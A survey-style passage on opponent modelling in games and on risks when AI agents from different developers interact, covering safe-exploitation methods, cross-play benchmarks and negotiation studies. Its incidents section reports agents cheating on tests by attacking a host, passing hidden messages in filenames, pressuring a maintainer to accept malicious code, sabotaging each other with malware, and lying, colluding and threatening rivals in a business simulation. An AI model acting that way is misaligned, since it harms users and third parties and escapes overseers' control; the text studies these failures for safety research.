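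Most of this caution reduces the agent's winnings, though. The agent gained only 18 percent of what was available, largely because small deviations take long to confirm. Distinguishing a frequency of 28 percent from one of 10 percent takes about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each group of situations. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips a hand, but these situations were so rare that the agent never confirmed the blunders and gained nothing.

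The budget is also a weaker guarantee than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. An agent can lose the full 0.15 chips every hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands, and still be within its limit.

### Outside two-player zero-sum games

These guarantees rely on the opponent gaining whenever the agent loses, which is always true in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, an opponent trying to do well may behave quite differently from one trying to do harm. In chicken, for example, a driver who goes straight risks −10 only if the opponent is willing to crash.

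The guaranteed value can also be too low to be useful, as with the hunter who always settles for hare. Damer and Gini describe a more extreme case, where the opponent has a punishing move that hurts the agent whatever the agent does. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a move that gave both players −5. The agent's guaranteed value would be −5 and every policy would achieve it, so always playing paper would count as perfectly safe, even though an opponent could beat it with scissors every round. Restricted Nash responses have a different problem. The modified game may have several equilibria, and the agent has to choose among them.

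Damer and Gini's alternative separates the two kinds of opponent. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability $w$ and otherwise plays the best response for its own payoff. Among the policies whose worst case is no more than $r$ below the guaranteed value, the agent chooses the one that does best under this assumption. In chicken, an agent that predicts a swerve would go straight if there were no limit, since a self-interested opponent would also swerve in response. With $r=1$, it can go straight at most one time in nine. The limit matters most when both drivers use this method, since without it they crash like two level 1 drivers.

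With three or more players, the agent's losses may not even show up where it looks for them. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give an example in which a third player has no choices to make. The payoffs are for the agent, the opponent and the bystander, in that order:

| | Opponent stays | Opponent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Old action** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **New action** | 0, −1, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |

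If the opponent stays, the agent loses nothing by taking its new action. But the opponent now has a reason to leave, and if it does, the agent loses 1. Checking the opponent's best possible payoff doesn't reveal this problem, because that payoff is 0 before and after the change, and the gain goes to the bystander.

Li and Huang study poker programs that compute a rough strategy in advance and refine parts of it during play. Refinement was provably safe with two players, but not with more. In three-player versions of two miniature poker games, refining without a check noticeably increased how much any one player could gain by switching strategy in 80 percent of cases in Kuhn and 12 percent in Leduc. Li and Huang prove an upper limit on this increase that a program can compute for each refinement. Keeping the old strategy whenever the limit was too high blocked every harmful change, while still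 allowing 41 percent of standard refinements in Kuhn and 86 percent in Leduc.

This is progress, but the measure covers only one player switching strategies at a time, not two opponents acting together. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, a low score also doesn't guarantee the agent any particular payoff.

### Training with caution and with imperfect adversaries

Another approach builds caution into training, so that the agent needs no model of the particular opponent it will meet. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, study players who choose noisily, as in quantal response, and also dislike the uncertainty that other players create. One standard way to express this dislike replaces the expected payoff of action $a$ with

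$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\sum_b q(b)\,e^{-\theta u(a,b)} \;=\; \min_{q'}\left[\sum_b q'(b)\,u(a,b) + \frac{1}{\theta}D(q'\|q)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the prediction, $\theta$ is the degree of risk aversion, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. As the right-hand side shows, this protects against a wrong model because the agent acts as if the truth might be some worse distribution $q'$, but gives less weight to distributions far from its prediction.

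Risk aversion reduces cooperation. A stag hunter with $\theta = 0.5$ must be 87 percent sure that the partner will join the hunt, rather than the 40 percent that suffices for a risk-neutral hunter. If the partner joins 80 percent of the time, the risk-averse hunter takes a payoff of 4, although hunting stag would bring 8 on average.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even with two players. Mazumdar and colleagues' main result is that players with enough risk aversion and noise can efficiently compute the resulting equilibrium in every finite game, and how much is enough doesn't depend on the payoffs. Some of the levels that suffice also reproduce average human play in 13 experimental games to within 1 percent. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the approach to games without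 a fixed end, under further conditions. These results help agents that all follow the same approach settle on an equilibrium, but they don't limit what an outsider could take from those agents.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) uses limited rationality as a training aid. To make a simulated robot robust, researchers often train it against an adversary that disturbs its movements. A perfect adversary makes training unstable, and the robot learns little about attacks from a random one. Here the adversary follows the quantal response formula, with the robot's loss as its payoff. The adversary's precision starts near zero, so it acts almost at random, and rises as the robot improves.

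On several simulated walking and navigation tasks, the resulting robots outperformed robots trained by standard adversarial methods and were more robust. The curriculum ends with a fully rational adversary, so it prepares the robot for the worst case and doesn't teach it to exploit weaker opponents.

Language models can combine several levels of reasoning without further training. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-2-70B, now an old model, to suggest a first strategy and improve it over several levels. At each level the model suggested replies to earlier strategies, and a simulation scored these replies in two of the method's three versions. One version replied only to the previous level, another to an even mixture of all earlier levels, and the third to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far. In auctions and resource-allocation games, the approach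 produced stronger and less exploitable strategies than asking the model directly. Replying to a mixture seems more sensible when the opponent's level is unknown, for the same reason that agents trained against mixed pools adapt better.

### What each method needs and what it guarantees

| Method | What the agent needs beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the level, play one higher | A policy for each level and a correct level 0 | None |
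| Reward-trained selector | The same policies, and opponents to train against | None |
| Restricted Nash response | A model, a value for $p$ and a game small enough to solve | The most gain from the model for a given exploitability |
| Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule | An exact equilibrium | Expected total no lower than in equilibrium |
| Response with a budget check | The game's value and a way to compute exact exploitability | Expected loss per hand within the budget |
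| Damer and Gini's response | Both players' payoffs, a prediction, $w$ and $r$ | Expected payoff at most $r$ below the guaranteed value |
| Risk-averse quantal response | The game or a simulator, and suitable levels of caution and noise | An equilibrium the players can compute |
| Adversary curriculum | A simulator and a set of possible disturbances | None |

The third, fourth and fifth guarantees in this table hold only in two-player zero-sum games. An agent can use any of the methods that limit losses without knowing the opponent's level, but it must know the rules and payoffs, which it usually doesn't in an open-ended negotiation.

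### When a model helps at all

Some opponents are hardly worth modelling. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to compete for food on a small map covered in fog. One kind of agent received a prediction of where its opponent was heading, and the other did not. The researchers then repeated the tests with the prediction blanked out. The table shows how many more pieces of food the modelling agent collected, out of seven on the map, in the settings where both kinds trained well:

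| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, prediction blanked out | Thin fog | Thin fog, prediction blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager used in training | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New forager | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker that follows the agent's moves | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against foragers, whose destinations the agent couldn't otherwise know. It made little difference against the tracker, which sees through the fog and tries to be first to the food nearest the agent. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's goal is the agent, so predicting the tracker adds little to what the agent already knows. The advantage also nearly disappeared on a map with densely placed food, where losing one piece matters less because another is close by.

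In settings where the plain agent trained badly, much of the advantage remained when the prediction was blanked out. There the model had mainly made training more stable, so a higher score doesn't prove that an agent is using its predictions. The study used only three training runs per setting, and some of the differences are within the noise. Blanking out an input can also disrupt a network that was trained with it.

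How much an opponent model helps also depends on what it predicts. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that predict an opponent's actions, its observations or the future state of the game. A method that predicts future states was among the best in a fully visible foraging game. In a predator-prey game with limited vision, it did worse than an agent with no opponent model when the opponents were similar to each other. A method that predicts actions and observations did well in miniature poker but struggled in the more complex games.

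The proposed agent learns how much weight to give each kind of prediction, including a prediction of its own future reward. It matched or beat the other methods in most tests. The methods' results generally differed more as the opponents became more varied, and all the methods did worse against opponents they hadn't trained with.

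## Risks when AI agents from different developers meet

Once a company releases an agent, the agent will mostly deal with others it never trained with. A shopping assistant from one developer may haggle with a sales agent from another, and neither developer can inspect the other's system. Some researchers think this creates a safety problem that work on single agents won't solve. Their argument has five premises:

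1. Agents with different makers and different goals will interact and adapt to each other.
2. Each will act on a limited model of the others.
3. These models will be wrong in systematic ways.
4. Some of the errors will be costly.
5. Tests of one agent at a time won't reveal them.

If all five hold, agents that each pass their developer's safety tests could still do serious harm together.

### How the harm could arise

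Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the possible failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

- *Miscoordination* means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it.
- *Conflict* means that agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for at least one of them and worse for none.
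- *Collusion* means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

A wrong model of another agent can easily cause miscoordination, and can cause some conflicts. Collusion, however, requires a pricing agent to keep its price high and predict that its rivals will do the same. Better opponent models could therefore reduce miscoordination but increase collusion. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve, but think conflict and collusion may get worse.

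A 2019 paper by Manheim discusses agents that optimise too hard on a flawed model. The flawed model is often implicit, because many systems have no component that predicts other agents and work as if the others were random noise or as if nobody were trying to mislead them. Developers can't easily check an assumption that nobody wrote down. For example, in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. One program always set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price well above the first's. Each treated its rival's price as a fact about the market, although that price was a reaction to its own.

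Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "deficient theory of mind" as one of six ways in which groups of language-model agents can fail. In their invented example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300 percent. The inventory agent orders enough stock to meet that demand, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250 percent. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. The paper considers only agents controlled by a single organisation, which could fix this problem by making the two agents consult each other. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can impose that rule.

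### How often such agents meet

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, although some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars or recommending actions to military commanders. Researchers expect such groups to become much more common. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents in 18 kinds of negotiation, including insurance claims, medical bills and salaries. In 13 of them, the other side is an institution.

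There is less direct evidence about agents from different developers than readers might expect from the argument. In most of the incidents and experiments that researchers cite to support the argument, a single company made or controlled all the agents. The claim that agents will adapt to each other is easier to accept, since language models already adapt within a conversation.

### Evidence that agents misjudge each other

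Every agent's model of the others is limited, but this does no harm if the model is good enough for the task. The argument depends on the errors being systematic. The number-guessing experiments showed that some language models' guesses about human opponents lean in a consistent direction, but the direction differs between models.

In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how badly agents with conflicting conventions can coordinate, but the researchers created the conflict deliberately, and a real car would follow local rules. In *Learning to Drive in New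 Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from separate training runs did about as well with each other as with their own copies, though they had all learned by the same method.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in a much wider range of situations. It drew on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks, in which 604 of 1,612 entries involved several actors making strategic choices. GPT-5.1 turned those 604 entries into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. Each model answered for both players separately, and a pair of answers counted as a success if it gave the highest total payoff.

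Overall, the models succeeded 61 percent of the time. Cobben and colleagues then combined answers from different models to see how mixed pairs would have done:

| Game | Success with a copy of itself | Change with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | −13 points |
| Chicken | 77% | −1 point |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but prefer different options) | 47% | +6 points |
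| Stag hunt | 57% | −7 points |
| Coordination (any match is equally good) | 80% | −8 points |
| No conflict (one option is best for both) | 100% | 0 |

Many of these failures don't come from misjudging the other player, since defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earns a higher payoff whatever that player does. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved mutual cooperation with its own copy in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas, but its success rate fell by 44 points with other models because many of them defected. Predicting this correctly would only have given Opus more reason to defect too.

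The stag hunt and coordination results are better evidence for the argument, since the players in those games prefer the same outcome. In the coordination scenarios, the models mostly chose whichever option came first. When the researchers shuffled the options, the success rate fell by 10.5 points on average, though only by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the first option works only if both players see the options in the same order, and agents from different developers may not.

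The benchmark can't measure how well a model predicts a particular opponent, because no model knew which opponent it faced or saw that opponent's earlier moves. The wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, models chose mutual defection in about 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 32 percent with the story. An agent's behaviour under one description of a situation may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour under another.

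### Unequal agents in negotiation and trade

A weaker agent can lose money for its user without any dramatic failure. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Compared with that baseline, weaker models took in 7 to 14 percent less when selling to DeepSeek-R1 and paid 1 to 2 percent more when buying from it. These figures come from only 39 cases that every pairing completed.

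Some of the losses seem to come from misjudging the other side. Buyers often revealed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and buyers sometimes accepted prices above retail. A buyer that thought even one step ahead would have expected sellers to use the budget this way.

Other losses had simpler causes. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, exceeded its spending limit in almost 12 percent of cases. Buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much each cause contributed, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

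In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their users to approve them. The company also ran three other markets for comparison. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

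For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet employees rated the deals equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. People who don't notice that their agent is doing badly have little reason to replace it.

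The experiment doesn't show that Haiku lost because it predicted other agents badly. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Much of that gap was already in the asking prices, which were set before either agent had a buyer to predict. Both models also came from the same developer.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites both studies as early evidence that poorly equipped agents lose predictably. It mentions baseline agent services as one proposed remedy and, as another, credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) says that widely available consumer agents could help people compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate. Someone with a weak agent might still do better than someone with none,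 but neither study compared the agents with people negotiating for themselves.

### What caused the recent incidents

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines three cases in which groups of agents did something harmful.

In the first case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their own cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they left each other messages in filenames and shared ways of breaking in. They understood each other well enough to work together, so a wrong model of another agent doesn't seem to have caused the attack. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were, which is a poor inference from others' behaviour. But Anderson thinks the agents would probably have found the messages only if they were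 already looking for ways to cheat.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It also coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The problem was again unwanted cooperation, not a failure of prediction.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. The group's system split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The hackers hid the purpose of the work, so the agents were wrong about it. This makes it the closest of the three cases to a failure of modelling others, but the agents were misled about the people giving the orders, not about how another AI agent would behave. Anthropic's monitoring also failed to recognise the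 attack once it was spread across many tasks.

These incidents are good evidence that groups of agents can be dangerous in ways that individual agents are not. They only weakly support the argument about agents from different developers, because each group came from a single developer and none of the harm happened because agents mispredicted each other.

Anderson also describes two experiments. In one, Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use in a shared codebase. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The conflicting instructions would have caused trouble even if the agents had predicted each other perfectly.

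The other experiment was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. Claude may have learned to expect hostility and so treated ordinary rivals and customers as hostile. That would be the kind of systematic error about other agents that the argument predicts, but the business training could also explain the behaviour.

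### Reasons to expect fewer failures

Many agents may be copies or close relatives of each other. Hammond and colleagues suggest that models built from the same base model may reason about one another more easily. In GT-HarmBench, models did better with their own copies, by 6 points on average. The exception was the battle of the sexes, where two copies often each chose the option they preferred, much as Mu's identical agents kept making the same choice. Copies also share blind spots. Reid and colleagues give the example of five fraud detectors, all built on one model, that miss the same scam and treat their agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong.

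Agents from different developers can also coordinate well. Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play cooperative games, then paired programs written by different companies' models. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, these mixed pairs scored higher than any earlier method had achieved with separately trained agents. The programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair, but some other pairs did worse than a program playing with itself.

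In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), language models played Hanabi without writing programs first. Teams that combined Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini tended to score between the two models' own self-play scores, without the sharp drop common among older reinforcement learning agents. Together these results are strong evidence that capable models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners when they share a goal, but they don't show what happens when the agents' interests differ.

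Agents that can communicate have less need to predict each other. If they share a goal, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, because none of them gains by lying. Announcements are less reliable when the agents' interests differ, and there may be no time for them when agents must act within a split second.

Cobben and colleagues tested messages, contracts and other arrangements by adding a few sentences to the prompts of six models. Every arrangement raised the average success rate, by amounts ranging from 3 points for contracts to 31 points for a trusted mediator. The mediator prompt recommended the best action to each player, so its result mainly shows that the models follow good advice.

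In chicken, however, promises to swerve raised the crash rate from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. Each model read the other driver's promise to swerve, so going straight looked like the best response, and both became level 1 drivers. A contract that actually bound both drivers would have prevented these crashes. Assurances are dangerous when each agent receives the other's promise but isn't told that its own side has made one.

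Repeated dealings can also lead to cooperation, as they did for the small networks that Weis and colleagues trained, but the language models in Liu's haggling experiment mostly didn't improve with practice. Some dealings, such as the sale of a used bicycle, happen only once. Repetition also gives a more capable agent time to exploit a weaker one, as ShapeLLM did. In markets, it can help sellers learn to collude, which is cooperation at the customers' expense.

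More capable models may make fewer mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, 22.4 percent of the deals made by the weakest group of models left one side with a loss. The figure was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the most capable ones. But a model can avoid such deals by checking its own costs, without predicting the other side. Cobben and colleagues found no steady relationship between a model's general ability and how often it reached the best joint outcome. When two agents divide a fixed gain, their relative ability matters more than their absolute ability, so if all agents improve but some remain much better than others, the weaker ones may keep losing.

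### Tests before release

A developer could test an agent in cross-play as follows:

1. Choose tasks close to the agent's real work, such as negotiating a refund or editing a shared codebase.
2. Pair the agent with its own copy, models from other developers, older and weaker models, and simple scripted programs.
3. Repeat each test with the roles swapped.
4. Compare the results with the agent's self-play score, and with what other agents achieve with the same partners.

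A low cross-play score doesn't show which agent is at fault. In GT-HarmBench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21 points lower with other models than in self-play, one of the largest drops, yet it was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models.

Developers don't need to run the agents together to test a single decision. Cobben and colleagues calculated their cross-play results from answers that each model had given separately. Tests of one agent can therefore reveal these failures in one-off choices, though the claim that they can't is more convincing for long interactions, in which each agent reacts to the other. In the incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, agents in supposedly separate runs found ways to communicate, so testers can be wrong about whether they are testing only one agent.

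Ordinary partners may never find an agent's worst weakness. Testers can look for it by training an opponent against the frozen agent, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. ShapeLLM shows a similar approach can work with small language models. Testers need to train a new opponent after every fix, as with the Go programs.

The usual measure of exploitability would leave out much of the damage in a negotiation. Suppose an item costs the seller 43 and is worth 63 to the buyer. The most the seller can guarantee itself is a gain of 0, by refusing to sell. If ordinary buyers leave the seller a gain of 10 and a trained buyer leaves it 2, its exploitability is still 0, because its gain never falls below that guarantee. But the seller has lost four fifths of its usual gain, so testers should report that loss as well.

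Developers seem to do little of this testing. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. One was Vending Bench Arena, and the other was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Neither appears to involve training an opponent to exploit the model. Most published cross-play tests come from outside researchers, who usually have to wait until a model is public.

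Testing unreleased models together would require competitors to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy could hinder this. They suggest governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A neutral tester could run the models against each other without giving either developer access to its rival's system.

Agents that work well with artificial partners may not work well with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict how well agents work with humans. It describes a planned study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent, to test whether the rankings hold.
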